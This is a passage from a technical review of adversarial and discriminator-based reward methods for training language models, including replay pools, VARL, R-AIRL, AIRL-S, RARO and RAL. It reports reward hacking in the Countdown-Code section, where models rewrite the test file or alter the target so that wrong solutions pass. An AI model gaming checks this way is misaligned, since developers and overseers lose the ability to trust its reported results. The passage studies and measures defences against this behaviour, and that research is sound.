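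In this example the discriminator is ideal and has forgotten nothing, and the reward changes because the negatives change. A real network can also forget, because training on refusals alters weights that it previously used to detect hallucinations. If the student hallucinates in 1 per cent of its answers, 92 per cent of groups of eight answers contain no hallucination from which the network could relearn. *Self-Supervised GAN to Counter Forgetting* (2018) describes another cause of forgetting. Once generated samples match the real data, the ideal discriminator gives everything the same score, so it no longer needs any of the features it has learned.

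### Replay in image generation and robotics

Researchers first studied this problem in generative adversarial networks (GANs). *Generative Adversarial Network Training is a Continual Learning Problem* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2018) shows a generator that should cover eight clusters of points but produces only one at a time. When the discriminator learns to reject that cluster, the generator moves on to the next and eventually returns to the first. *Catastrophic forgetting and mode collapse in GANs* (Thanh-Tung and Tran, 2018) adds that the discriminator forgets more when successive versions of the generator differ more.

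The usual remedy, a buffer of past negatives, is older than both papers. In *Learning from Simulated and Unsupervised Images through Adversarial Training*, Shrivastava, Pfister and colleagues (2016) trained a network to make computer-generated pictures of eyes look real, and used the pictures to train a gaze estimator. They reasoned that a generated image remains fake however long ago the network made it. They therefore drew half of the generated images in each discriminator batch from a fixed-size buffer, in which new images replaced old ones at random. The gaze estimator's average error was 7.8 degrees with the buffer and 12.2 without it. The unrefined pictures gave an error of 11.2 degrees, so refinement without the buffer increased the error.

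Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, brought replay to imitation learning for a different reason. Robots take a long time to collect new experience, so their method, DAC, trains both the policy and the discriminator on stored experience, and the discriminator takes all its negatives from the store. DAC needed about a tenth as many interactions with the environment. Kostrikov and colleagues recognised that the stored negatives represent a mixture of all past policies instead of the current one. Weighting each sample by its relative probability under the current policy would correct this, but these weights are hard to estimate and can make the updates noisy. The researchers left the weights out and found that the method still worked.

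### Cycling in a language model

*Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) also gives direct evidence of the problem in language models. It trains one model to act as both the policy and a critic. The critic sees an expert's answer beside the policy's and must pick the expert's or declare a tie. Half of the critic's pairs come from a buffer of all past outputs.

Without the buffer, the critic's reward began to oscillate severely after about 300 steps, and the critic ended up outputting ties by default. The accuracy of a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems fell from 41.3 to 35.4 per cent, roughly the accuracy reached with SFT. The difference is slightly more than twice its standard error, which accounts for the choice of test problems but not for variation between training runs.

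Cai and colleagues conclude that the policy was cycling through tricks that the critic had forgotten. This is plausible, but their evidence is the reward curve, and they give no examples of the tricks. The policy and critic also share weights, so training the policy may itself cause some of the forgetting, and a separate discriminator might forget less. A buffer also doesn't always prevent oscillation, since the rewards still oscillated when they used one to train a larger model to write poetry.

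### Half of each batch from a pool

Ma and colleagues keep GAD's separate discriminator and change only its training batches. At each step, half of the batch pairs the teacher's answers with the student's new ones, and the other half is a random sample from a pool of earlier comparisons. The discriminator trains on this batch before it scores the new answers for GRPO. The new comparisons then replace the oldest ones in the pool.

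The student therefore learns only from its current answers, and old answers affect it only through the reward. The pool holds 4,096 comparisons, equivalent to the latest 16 steps. It starts empty, so new comparisons make up the shortfall in the first few batches. Pooled comparisons replace new ones instead of enlarging the batch, so the discriminator trains on as many comparisons and takes as many steps as in GAD.

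### What the mixture changes

Let π_t be the current student, h the distribution of answers in the pool, and ρ the share of each batch that comes from the pool. The negative generator is then

q(y|x) = (1 − ρ) · π_t(y|x) + ρ · h(y|x)

The ideal reward is still the logarithm of the density ratio, now with this mixture as q. Ma and colleagues illustrate the effect with two answers, A and B. The teacher gives them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, while the student gives them 0.2 and 0.8. With fresh negatives, A's reward is higher than B's by log 16, or 2.77. If the pool contains A and B equally often and ρ = 0.5, the mixture is (0.35, 0.65) and the gap falls to 2.01.

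They present the smaller gap as protection against overreacting to a temporary shift in the student's answers. But the gap of 2.77 correctly reflects this student's large distance from the teacher, and if the shift is not temporary, the pool only weakens the correction. With only two kinds of answer, the size of the gap would not affect GRPO, because standardisation removes it. The pool matters when it changes the order or relative spacing of three or more scores, as in the hallucination example.

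The formula also assumes that the discriminator trains on old and new answers to the same prompt together. This almost never happens, because each prompt comes up once per pass through the data, and a pass takes 374 steps while the pool covers only 16 steps. Any effect of mixing therefore depends on how the discriminator generalises from one prompt to another.

Ma and colleagues also derive a condition under which the pool makes the learned reward more accurate. They measure accuracy as the mean squared distance from the ideal fresh-negative reward, ignoring constants that depend only on the prompt. Training on fresh negatives produces an error equal to its variance, V_fresh, which is how much the learned reward varies with the randomness of training (they assume that it has no bias). The pool adds a bias, because it changes the ideal reward, but it may lower the variance to V_pool. The pool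 therefore reduces the error if

V_fresh − V_pool > bias²

In the example with A and B, the bias in the gap is 2.77 − 2.01 = 0.77, and its square is 0.59. If the estimated gap has a standard error of 1 without the pool, the pool must reduce the standard error to below 0.64. Ma and colleagues assume that the condition holds without measuring either side of it.

A more basic problem is that the condition treats the fresh-negative reward as correct. In the hallucination example, that reward is zero for a hallucination, so the −1.61 penalty that the pool preserves counts as an error. The result can justify a pool that reduces noise, but not one meant to keep penalising old faults.

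Another result comes closer to that purpose. Because the loss is never negative, the loss on the mixture is at least ρ times the loss on the old comparisons. A discriminator that badly misjudges the old comparisons therefore can't reach a low total loss. This protects only against faults that are still in the pool.

### Results

The teacher data were the 192,014 GPT-5 Chat answers released with GAD, although the reported step counts imply that the main setup used only about half of them. For each student, Ma and colleagues trained GAD and the pooled version from the same warmed-up model with the same data order, and repeated this with three random seeds. Three judge models rated the students' answers on LMSYS, Dolly, Vicuna and SelfInstruct. The figures are averaged over these four benchmarks and use GAD's scale, where 50 is a tie with the reference answer.

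| Student | Judge | Before | SeqKD | GAD | With pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-72B | 48.1 | 48.2 | 48.7 | 49.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3.5-27B | 41.5 | 42.5 | 42.6 | 43.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-3-27B | 42.4 | 43.2 | 45.1 | 47.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-72B | 46.0 | 47.0 | 48.1 | 49.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3.5-27B | 37.5 | 39.2 | 41.6 | 42.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-3-27B | 39.8 | 41.4 | 43.1 | 45.1 |

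The pool raised these averages by 1.0 to 2.0 points over GAD. The pooled version also led in all 24 combinations of student, judge and benchmark, by 0.7 to 3.3 points. Ma and colleagues rightly warn against treating these as 24 independent tests, since all three judges scored the same answers. Still, such a consistent lead in a matched comparison is good evidence that the pool helped. However, Ma and colleagues don't report answer lengths. GAD's students wrote longer answers than the teacher, and if the pool encouraged still longer ones, that alone might explain the higher scores.

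In one pair of runs, they also recorded how often the discriminator scored the teacher's answer above the student's latest one, checking before each of 748 updates. This accuracy fell below 50 per cent six times with GAD and once with the pool. The lowest accuracy was 41.4 per cent with GAD and 46.1 per cent with the pool, and the standard deviation over time was 8.7 points with GAD and 6.8 with the pool. The averages were similar, at 89.4 and 90.3 per cent. When accuracy is below 50 per cent, the discriminator usually scores the student's answers above the teacher's, so the student is learning from a misleading reward. But this was rare even with GAD. Each discriminator also scored a different student, so accuracy may have varied less with the pool partly because that student changed more steadily.

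This measurement uses only new answers, but a test of forgetting needs old ones. Ma and colleagues nearly ran such a test. They had the warmed-up student write eight answers to each of 128 held-out prompts, then scored them with both final discriminators. Within each group of eight, the two discriminators' rankings had an average correlation of 0.80, so the pool did change the reward. But they do not report how often each discriminator scored the teacher's answers above these old ones, which would have shown whether GAD's discriminator had forgotten more.

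### How far back the pool should reach

Ma and colleagues tested only two values of ρ, 0 and 0.5. They also list schemes that sample recent or high-loss comparisons more often, but give no results for them. Weighting by recency could hardly have made a difference with this pool, because the oldest comparison would still have had 98 per cent of the newest one's weight.

Long-term memory is an unlikely explanation for the gains, because the pool covers only the last sixteen steps, about 2 per cent of the adversarial phase. The average pooled answer is about eight steps old. If the student abandoned a fault 100 steps ago, the pool contains no examples from when that fault was common. Cycling over a few steps is still possible, but the oscillations that Cai and colleagues saw took about 300 steps to appear.

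The variety of the training data may matter more than the age of the negatives. Each prompt and teacher answer appears in up to eight new comparisons, while the pooled comparisons come from 16 earlier batches with other prompts. Replacing half of the new comparisons with pooled ones therefore gives the discriminator more distinct prompts and teacher answers per update. To separate the two effects, Ma and colleagues could have had the current student answer the pool's prompts again.

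A replay buffer can cover more of training without using more storage. Reservoir sampling keeps a uniform random sample of everything seen so far in a pool of fixed size, and *Right in the Right Way* uses it for half of each discriminator batch. After 748 steps, a reservoir of 4,096 comparisons would hold about five or six from each step. Sampling from the whole run in this way would be closer to fictitious play, from which α-SPIN took its mixture of all past models. By contrast, *TAD* (2026), a method for distilling robot policies, keeps only the latest four batches, to reduce overfitting to any one of them. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) stores both positives and negatives across training.

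The best evidence for including much older negatives comes from *ORPO-Distill* (Singh, Vaddina and Birru, 2025). It trained two small student models on a teacher's correct reasoning, with each student's own incorrect reasoning as negatives, and averaged accuracy over five question-answering datasets.

| Source of the negatives | TinyLlama 1.1B | InternLM 2.5 1.8B |
|---|---|---|
| Initial student | 41.36 | 53.93 |
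| Latest student, after each pass | 38.97 | 50.46 |
| Half from each | 43.17 | 55.84 |

Singh and colleagues suggest that the latest student's mistakes are less varied and closer to correct reasoning, while the initial student's mistakes restore some variety. However, their method, like SODA, trains the student directly on the pairs, without a separate reward model. This may explain why fixed negatives beat fresh ones here but led to reward hacking with GAD's frozen discriminator.

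### The bias from old negatives

As with SPIN, old negatives can push a student away from the teacher after the two match. Suppose the student already writes A and B with the teacher's probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, but the pool still contains them equally often. The mixture is then (0.65, 0.35), and

r(A) − r(B) = log(0.8/0.65) − log(0.2/0.35) = 0.77

Fresh negatives would make the gap zero, and the student could stay where it is, but the reward still favours A when the negatives come from the pool. The student would have to write A 110 per cent of the time for the mixture to match the teacher, so as long as the pool stays the same, the reward favours A even if the student writes nothing else.

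The pool changes as the student's new answers enter it. Suppose the student moves at every step to the share of A that brings the mixture closest to the teacher. With a 16-step pool, the student's share of A jumps to 100 per cent, falls to about 72 per cent by the time the original contents have left, and then settles towards 80. The student can stay at the teacher's distribution only once the pool matches that distribution too.

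A real student changes much more slowly, so the bias is smaller. If its share of A rises by 0.1 percentage points per step, the pool lags by less than one point, and the unwanted gap when the student matches the teacher is about 0.03. A short pool causes little bias because it holds only recent samples, but for the same reason it retains few old faults. A reservoir covering the whole run would retain more old faults and cause more bias.

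The same bias affects DAC. *Imitation Learning via Off-Policy Distribution Matching* (Kostrikov, Nachum and Tompson, 2019) points out that DAC does not guarantee a match with the expert, especially when the stored behaviour is far from the current policy's. *Adversarial Imitation Learning via Boosting* (2024) calls this a fundamental problem. The 2019 paper's method, ValueDICE, can add the same stored samples to both the expert's side and the policy's side, so that the added samples cancel when the expert and policy match. In the example with A and B, adding the pool to both sides in equal parts removes the gap by making each side (0.65, 0.35).

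For a language model, this repair would also remove the memory. In the hallucination example, adding the early student's answers to both sides gives the positives probabilities of (0.7, 0.25, 0.05) and the negatives (0.5, 0.25, 0.25). The reward for a hallucination returns to zero, 1.61 above that for a refusal, so the student again has a reason to switch back to hallucinating. Weighting old answers to match the current student would have a similar effect. A developer can't remove the bias and keep the extra penalty on old faults, because they are the same thing.

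Replaying old answers as negatives can help or hurt, depending on what those answers were. If the teacher hallucinates 5 per cent of the time, a pool full of hallucinations can push the student below that rate. But if the teacher refuses 5 per cent of requests for good reason, a pool full of refusals will push the student to answer some requests it should decline.

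## Correct outputs as negatives: bug fixing and stories with VARL

Ma and colleagues choose old negatives by age alone. *Right in the Right Way*, by researchers at MIT, also considers whether a negative is correct. Its method, verifier-gated adversarial reinforcement learning (VARL), trains a policy on tasks where a program or a judge can check the answer, and uses only outputs that pass the check as negatives. The discriminator then can't use correctness to tell demonstrations from negatives, so it must use other differences, such as style.

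### A check multiplied by a score

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) gives an output a reward of 1 if it passes an automatic check, such as a set of unit tests, and 0 if it fails. A policy that has to fix a bug can therefore earn the full reward by rewriting the whole program, even if the developer wanted a small correction. VARL multiplies the result of the check by a discriminator's score:

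R(x, y) = pass(x, y) · D( φ(y), x )

Here pass is 1 or 0, D is the discriminator's probability that the answer is a demonstration, and φ is a feature map that extracts the parts or properties of the answer that the discriminator receives as input. GRPO then trains the policy on R.

The log-ratio that Sun and van der Schaar use as a reward would not work as the second factor, because it can be negative. A correct answer with D = 0.1 would get log(0.1/0.9), or −2.2, while a wrong answer gets 0, so the policy would earn more reward by answering incorrectly. VARL compares four options, and only D itself is both bounded and never negative. D also leaves a useful signal once the policy's correct answers match the demonstrations, because those answers all get 0.5 while wrong answers still get 0.

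With an ideal discriminator, the expected reward is the pass rate multiplied by a measure of how closely the features of the passing outputs match those of the demonstrations. This result holds only if the negatives are filtered to include only passing outputs.

### Why the negatives must pass

The researchers give a practical reason for using only correct outputs as negatives, which is that the discriminator's score for a wrong answer never affects the reward. If wrong answers were among the negatives, the discriminator could lower its loss by learning to recognise obvious mistakes, and might learn little about style.

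Suppose human programmers are always right, and make a small fix 90 per cent of the time and rewrite the program the other 10 per cent. The table compares the ideal discriminator's scores with and without the filter.

| Output | Demonstrator | Policy | D, all outputs as negatives | D, passing outputs only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small correct fix | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| Correct rewrite | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
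| Wrong fix | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | – |

Both discriminators give the small fix 36 times the odds of being a demonstration that they give the rewrite. The filter doubles the share of each correct output among the negatives, which leaves this ratio unchanged. An ideal discriminator would therefore learn nothing more about style from filtered negatives, so the practical argument applies only to real networks with limited training.

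VARL updates the discriminator only when its accuracy is below 80 per cent, which strengthens that argument. If four-fifths of the policy's outputs are wrong, a discriminator that rejects those and accepts everything else is right on 90 per cent of a balanced batch. Without the filter, the discriminator could stop training before it had learned anything about style.

Żołna, Reed and colleagues (2019), in *Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning*, instead cut the robot's attempts short so that successes rarely appeared among the negatives. They trained simulated robot arms on 100 human demonstrations per task. They argued that once a robot succeeds as often as the expert, the discriminator can only separate the two by irrelevant features, such as the colour of the gripper. Their robots had no other reward, so their only signal for learning to succeed came from the discriminator. In VARL,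 the check can supply that signal, but a discriminator that cannot use correctness will still use any other difference between the demonstrations and the negatives.

### What the discriminator sees

The feature map is meant to hide from the discriminator the differences that the policy should not imitate. For example, human bug fixes come without reasoning text, so a discriminator that saw the policy's reasoning could identify every negative from that alone. This is an extreme case of the problem Sun and van der Schaar expected when positives and negatives have different sources.

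Stories need a more elaborate feature map. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite describes each story under five headings (plot, characters, coherence, style and originality) in at most three sentences each, and the discriminator receives only this description. When the researchers gave it the full text instead, it relied heavily on length. The policy's stories swung between long and short during training, and the reward from the check ended up lower.

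Peng, Ma and colleagues (2021) used a similar design earlier in computer animation. *AMP* trained simulated characters to complete tasks while moving like recorded actors. Its discriminator received joint rotations, velocities and the positions of hands and feet, but no information about the task, so they could use it for several tasks. However, they added the task and style rewards with equal weights instead of multiplying them.

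A feature map leaves the policy free to change whatever the map hides. This can be useful, as when VARL's policy learned to search through many more possible solutions in its reasoning, but it would let bad behavior develop undetected. The story descriptions also contain Gemini's opinions, because the prompt asks it to assess originality and emotional impact. The discriminator therefore learns partly from those opinions, including any biases in them.

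Żołna and colleagues suppressed irrelevant features without having to list them. They penalised their discriminator for telling expert and robot apart in the opening frames, before either had done much of the task. The robots reached expert level on all four main tasks with this penalty. They did worse on every task with shortened attempts alone, and failed completely on one.

### Batches and buffers

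At each step, VARL's policy writes eight outputs for each of 128 prompts. The discriminator uses at most one of the eight as a negative, which keeps demonstrations and negatives balanced. It trains with the binary loss. The first 20 steps are a warm-up in which only the discriminator trains.

Half the negatives come from a buffer of the most recent passing outputs, and half from a buffer holding a random sample of all passing outputs since training began. Like Ma and colleagues' much shorter pool, the buffers are meant to prevent forgetting and cycling.

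Reservoir sampling keeps the second buffer close to a uniform sample without storing every output. Suppose the buffer has room for k outputs. The first k go in. When a later output arrives as the nth overall, the algorithm draws a random whole number from 1 to n. If the number is k or less, the new output replaces the one in that position. Otherwise, the algorithm discards it. The new output therefore enters with probability k/n.

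The older outputs end up with the same probability. Before the nth output arrived, each was in the buffer with probability k/(n−1). The new output displaces any particular one with probability 1/n, so an older output is still there with probability

k/(n−1) · (n−1)/n = k/n

If the buffer holds 1,000 outputs and 10,000 have passed so far, each has a 10 per cent chance of being in the buffer, regardless of when it was generated. The sample is uniform over passing outputs, not over training steps, so if the pass rate triples during training, a late step contributes three times as many negatives as an early one.

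The researchers tested the feature map, the form of the reward and the KL penalty. They did not test VARL without the filter, either buffer, the warm-up or the accuracy threshold, so the separate effects of these are unknown.

There is some indirect evidence for drawing equally on old and new data. Rolnick, Ahuja and colleagues (2018), in *Experience Replay for Continual Learning*, trained a network on three simulated navigation tasks in rotation. These are its average scores over the whole of training on two of them:

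| Share of replayed experience | Exploring for objects | Rooms with keys |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.99 | 10.87 |
| 25% | 30.28 | 17.86 |
| 50% | 31.40 | 18.13 |
| 100% | 31.09 | 13.39 |

Rolnick and colleagues found that the exact ratio of old to new experience hardly mattered as long as the network trained on both. But their policy still had to perform the old tasks, whereas a discriminator doesn't need to remember every old output. Old negatives also bias the discriminator's reward.

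### Bug fixing

The first experiment used 22,000 faulty Python programs from programming competitions, each with unit tests and a human fix. The 500 test programs came from different problems. VARL raised the share of programs fixed correctly from about 50 to about 65 per cent, while keeping its edits small. RLVR reached similar accuracy but made much larger edits, despite a prompt instruction not to rewrite everything from scratch.

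In one published example, a program stores the result of Python's `sort` method, which returns `None`, and uses the wrong operator for powers. The SFT model corrected the operator but missed the sorting bug. RLVR replaced the whole program and still got it wrong. VARL fixed both bugs and left the rest of the program almost unchanged.

The researchers also trained a policy on the discriminator's score alone, without the check. This policy made small edits, as humans do, but its accuracy did not improve. The discriminator's negatives were unfiltered and so included wrong fixes, which an ideal discriminator would have penalised. This one evidently learned to recognise small edits but not to tell which programs worked, perhaps because seeing how much of a program has changed is much easier than predicting whether it will pass its tests.

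This result supports using a separate check but counts against the practical argument for the filter. The argument was that wrong answers among the negatives would make the discriminator learn less about style, but the policy still learned style from it. The filter may still have helped VARL, for example by making training more stable. Testing this would require a run that keeps the check in the reward but trains the discriminator on all outputs.

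### Stories

In the second experiment, the researchers trained a Llama model on 25,000 writing prompts from Reddit, each paired with a highly rated human story. No program can check whether a story is good, so a Gemini model compared two stories for the same prompt and chose the better one. GPT-5.5 judged the final results on 200 test prompts. VARL's win rate against the human stories rose from about 2 to about 22 per cent, with a standard error of about 3 points.

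RLVR won slightly more often, but its stories became much more alike. More than half had an ominous tone, compared with 10 per cent of the human stories, and about 30 per cent were overwritten, compared with almost none from the other methods. VARL was the only method that clearly raised the win rate while keeping the stories varied and close to the human ones. The researchers measured closeness with 15 categories, such as tone, pacing and type of ending. Several of these overlap with the descriptions given to VARL's discriminator, so the measure somewhat favours VARL.

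A negative also means something different in this experiment. If the Gemini judge compared the policy's story with the human one, as GPT-5.5 did in the evaluation, every negative was a story that the judge had preferred to a human story. The discriminator still learned to score it low, which makes sense if the label means only that a model wrote the story. For example, if the judge favors ominous endings and the policy learns to write them, they become common among the passing outputs, and the discriminator learns to treat them as a sign of model-written stories.

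Such a strict check would also leave few negatives at the start. With a 2 per cent win rate, 85 per cent of groups of eight would contain no passing story. Those groups would give the discriminator no negatives, and the policy would learn nothing from them because all their rewards would be zero.

### A number task with a faulty checker

The third experiment used the task from *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026), in which a model must combine a few numbers to reach a target. The model receives one file for its solution and another containing the test, and it returns both. It can therefore cheat by rewriting the test to accept anything.

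The VARL researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on answers from OpenAI's o4-mini, 10 per cent of which cheated, and then trained it with each method on the faulty check. They measured true accuracy with an untouched copy of the test. VARL raised accuracy from about 20 to about 60 per cent, close to the result of training on the untouched test. The model trained with VARL cheated in 1 per cent of its outputs, compared with more than 96 per cent for RLVR, even with a KL penalty. A policy trained on the discriminator alone rarely cheated, but its accuracy improved little, as in bug fixing.

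The filter cannot remove cheating outputs here, because they pass the faulty check. They become negatives, and the discriminator can learn to penalise them. The demonstrations contain cheating too, however, so the ideal score depends on how often the policy cheats:

| Share of passing outputs that cheat | D for a cheating output | D for an honest solution |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.91 | 0.48 |
| 10% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
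| 50% | 0.17 | 0.64 |
| 96% | 0.09 | 0.96 |

As long as the policy cheats less often than the demonstrator, an ideal discriminator encourages it to cheat more. This may be why VARL's cheating rate rose briefly around step 30 before falling back almost to zero. The researchers attribute the fall, like the results in the table, to the discriminator learning to recognise cheating as the model's work once it became common.

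But the ideal scores would hold the rate near 10 per cent, not 1. The rate may be lower because most groups of eight contain no cheating output when cheating is rare, so GRPO has nothing to reinforce. The discriminator may also have kept the penalty it learned when cheating was common. In either case, the low rate depends on imperfect training, and a longer run might not preserve it.

Adding the two parts of the reward instead of multiplying them gave similar results in bug fixing but substantially worse results on the number task. In the last row of the table, a cheating output gets a reward of 0.09 with multiplication and 1.09 with addition. A policy that solves 20 per cent of problems honestly would average 0.19 with multiplication, which is more than it would get by cheating. With addition, cheating would get the higher reward unless the discriminator gave failed honest attempts an average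 score above about 0.88.

The measure of true accuracy may miss one kind of cheating. The solution file also contains the numbers and the target, so a model can change the target to a value it can reach. When Khalifa and colleagues trained the same Qwen model with reinforcement learning but no SFT, it cheated on about 60 per cent of problems, always by changing the target. The VARL researchers say they measure true accuracy by running the model's own solution file against the original test. Unless that test also restores the original target, it would count a solution with a changed target as correct.

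## Reasoning tasks: model answers and corrupted solutions as negatives

VARL's discriminator doesn't need to assess correctness because a separate check does. Without such a check, the reward model has to learn from the demonstrations which solutions are right, and it may learn the expert's style instead.

*AIRL-S* (Jin, Zhou et al., 2025) takes both positives and negatives from the policy itself. *Learning a Dense Reasoning Reward Model from Expert Demonstration* (Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar, 2025) adds corrupted copies of the expert's solutions to the negatives, a method now called R-AIRL. RARO (Cai et al.) trains a critic to compare the policy's answer with the expert's. *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (Bou, Valdes-Aleman et al., 2026) trains a separate judge on final answers without any reasoning, a method called reinforced adversarial learning (RAL).

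| System | Positives | Negatives | Source of each training batch's negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIRL-S | The policy's own correct solutions | All of the policy's current solutions | Current policy |
| R-AIRL | Expert solutions, and policy solutions that reach the expert's answer | Policy solutions that reach another answer, and corrupted expert solutions | The latest 50 batches |
| RARO | Expert answers | Policy answers | Half current policy, half all earlier steps |
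| RAL | Reference answers | Policy answers | Current policy; in one experiment, a third from earlier steps |

### Corrupted solutions

For GSM8K, Fanconi and colleagues automatically corrupt the expert's solutions in three ways. If the solution is "5 × 12 = 60, 60 − 8 = 52, answer 52", flipping a sign gives 60 + 8 = 52, shifting a number might give 5 × 12 = 63, and swapping the answer with an earlier number gives the answer 60. For multiple-choice questions in medicine (MedReason) and in many academic subjects (MMLU-Pro), ChatGPT-5.2 writes a plausible argument for each wrong option.

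A reward model can learn where a solution fails from a corrupted copy of a demonstration, because the two match up to the first change. R-AIRL's discriminator produces a score at every token. Suppose each token has the label of its whole solution, and the data contain one demonstration and one copy with a flipped sign. The text before the sign appears once as a positive and once as a negative, so its ideal score is log 1 = 0. From the flipped sign onwards, the copy's text appears only as a negative, so its ideal score has no lower limit. A wrong solution from the policy is less informative, since its wording usually differs from the demonstration's long before the mistake.

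To test this, Fanconi and colleagues inserted a single error into correct GSM8K solutions and looked for the largest drop in reward. With a reward for every token, the drop came within one token of the error in 48 to 66 per cent of cases, depending on the model, against about 12 per cent by chance. But these errors were of the same kinds as the training corruptions, and many leave an equation that doesn't balance. A model's own mistakes may more often be correct arithmetic on the wrong quantities. For natural mistakes, Fanconi and colleagues give only examples. In one, the reward fell at "12 − 2/3(12) = 4", which they identify as the first wrong step. That equation balances, so the reward model had apparently learned to do more than check arithmetic.

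### Labelling solutions by their answers

The first version of R-AIRL (October 2025) labeled every policy solution as a negative, even a correct one. The current version compares final answers and labels a policy solution as a positive if it reaches the expert's answer. Fanconi and colleagues tested the change on GSM8K with Qwen2.5-3B. The last column of the table below gives the chance that a correct solution scores above a wrong one.

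| Training data for the reward model | Policy accuracy | Gain from picking the best-scoring answer | Correct above wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| All policy solutions as negatives | 31% | +4 | 62% |
| Matching solutions as positives | 56% | +8 | 77% |
| The same, with shifted numbers | 58% | +10 | 78% |
| The same, with swapped answers | 56% | +15 | 84% |
| The same, with flipped signs | 56% | +18 | 85% |

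The correlation between reward and correctness rose from 0.18 to 0.47 with the new labels, and to 0.54 with all the corruptions. The corruptions also reduced the correlation between reward and format from 0.28 to 0.11. This is good evidence that simply contrasting expert and policy solutions mostly taught the reward model the expert's style. The corruptions made the reward model better at ranking solutions but hardly changed the accuracy of the policy trained on it, and the paper does not explain why.

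On GSM8K and multiple-choice questions, the matching rule also acts as a verifier, because it compares an answer with the expert's, although Fanconi and colleagues describe R-AIRL as needing no external verifier. A developer could instead reward the model directly for matching the expert's answers. When the researchers did so, accuracy was 1 to 5 points higher than with the best version of R-AIRL in all nine combinations of model and dataset. Neither approach would work for essays or proofs, where two good answers rarely match.

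R-AIRL keeps positives and negatives in separate buffers and trains the discriminator on a balanced mixture of the two, with three discriminator updates per policy update. The balance matters because the policy writes fewer wrong solutions as it improves. Reusing old samples is also safer here than in GAD with a pool, because the old negatives are still wrong and correct solutions stay among the positives. The paper does not include a run without the buffers.

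### Positives and negatives from one model

AIRL-S goes further and replaces the expert's solutions with the policy's own. An automatic check finds the correct ones, which go into a buffer as positives, while all of the current policy's solutions serve as negatives. Suppose the policy is right 40 per cent of the time and the buffer matches its current correct solutions. Each correct solution is then 2.5 times as common among the positives as among the negatives, so its ideal reward is log 2.5, or 0.92, whatever its style, while wrong solutions never occur among the positives.

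The same reasoning gives a reward for partial solutions without labels on the steps. For an ideal discriminator, the density ratio of a partial solution is the policy's chance of finishing correctly from there, divided by its average chance. The reward is the log of this ratio. If a good start raises the chance from the average of 40 per cent to 80 per cent, the reward is log 2, or 0.69. If the next step lowers the chance to 10 per cent, the reward becomes log 0.25, or −1.39.

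Jin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 160,000 questions, giving equal weight to this reward and the check. The model's average over eight benchmarks in mathematics, science and code rose from 48.9 to 57.5. On MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, training with the check alone gave 76.6 per cent, the learned reward alone 79.4 and the combination 80.2. The learned reward therefore seems to add something to the check, although each score has a standard error of nearly 2 points. Because the positive and negative samples share a source, the reward model learns nothing from problems the policy never solves, where an expert would help most.

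### A critic that reasons and compares

RARO uses only final answers from the expert. The critic, which is the same model as the policy, reasons about the expert's answer and the policy's before picking one or declaring a tie. The critic's input does not include the policy's reasoning.

Cai and colleagues train both the critic and the policy by reinforcement learning. On mathematics, the critic earns 1 for picking the expert's answer and 0.55 for declaring a tie, while the policy earns 1 if the critic picks its answer and 0.6 for a tie. If the two answers are identical, the critic can only guess, which earns 0.5 on average, so declaring a tie earns it more. The policy then gets 0.6 every time instead of 0 or 1 with equal probability. A right answer therefore earns the policy more on average than a wrong one, as long as the critic picks its wrong answers less than 60 per cent of the time.

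The ablations used a 1.5-billion-parameter model on DeepMath, a collection of varied mathematics problems. The full method reached 41.3 per cent accuracy. Accuracy fell to 35.9 per cent without the critic's reasoning, 36.9 when the critic classified one answer at a time, 38.6 without ties and 39.4 with separate models for policy and critic. Cai and colleagues call all four drops significant, but each score has a standard error of about 1.9, so only the first drop is as large as twice its own standard error. The training curves do support having the critic reason and compare answers. Without reasoning, the critic declared a tie every time, so the policy had nothing to learn from. Without the comparison, the policy's reward varied much more.

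Sharing one model limits the time the critic adds to each training step. On the number puzzle Countdown, a RARO step took 15 per cent longer than a step with a verifiable reward, and on DeepMath it took 32 per cent longer, though RARO also needed more steps.

### A judge trained on answers alone

RAL's judge receives a question and one answer at a time. Without reasoning first, it outputs a single token that classifies the answer as a reference or a model's. Bou and colleagues train the judge with the binary loss and use its probability for "reference" as the policy's only reward. As in VARL, they pause the judge's training when its recent accuracy exceeds a threshold, which is 75 per cent on most tasks. The judge can be much larger than the policy.

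RARO's critic failed without reasoning, but RAL's judge works without it. Two possible reasons are that RAL's judge cannot declare a tie and that its probability gives the policy a graded reward even when the judge is uncertain.

The first tests were multiplying four-digit numbers, solving Countdown-Code puzzles, and working out a molecule's chemical formula from SMILES, a text notation for its structure. Each multiplication or chemistry question has only one right answer, which the reference always gives. If the policy gives that answer with probability a, the ideal judge scores it 1 / (1 + a), which is 0.67 at 50 per cent accuracy and 0.51 at 95 per cent, and scores every wrong answer zero. On these two tasks, correctness is therefore the only feature of the expert's answers that the judge can learn.

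A real judge cannot reliably multiply four-digit numbers in one pass, but partial checks are enough to start with, such as checking that the last digit of 4,321 × 5,678 is 8. Larger judges' scores tracked the size of the error more closely, and these judges trained better policies. On multiplication, a 0.6-billion-parameter policy reached 86.1 per cent with a judge of the same size and 94.9 per cent with a 4-billion-parameter judge. On Countdown, a 1.7-billion-parameter policy reached 71.8 per cent with a judge of the same size and 87.8 per cent with a 32-billion-parameter judge.

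Countdown puzzles often have several solutions, so the judge can also learn which forms are more common in GPT-5.5's reference solutions. If the policy writes a correct expression twice as often as GPT-5.5 does, the ideal judge gives it a score of only 0.33. This may be why the judge's accuracy stayed above 50 per cent on Countdown but fell close to chance on multiplication.

The judge also receives information besides the references. Its multiplication prompt describes the reference as the exact product, and its Countdown prompt lists the rules of the puzzle and indicates whether the model changed the test file. A 32-billion-parameter judge might apply those rules fairly well before any training. Bou and colleagues did not use an untrained judge as the reward on these tasks, so it is unclear how much the references contributed.

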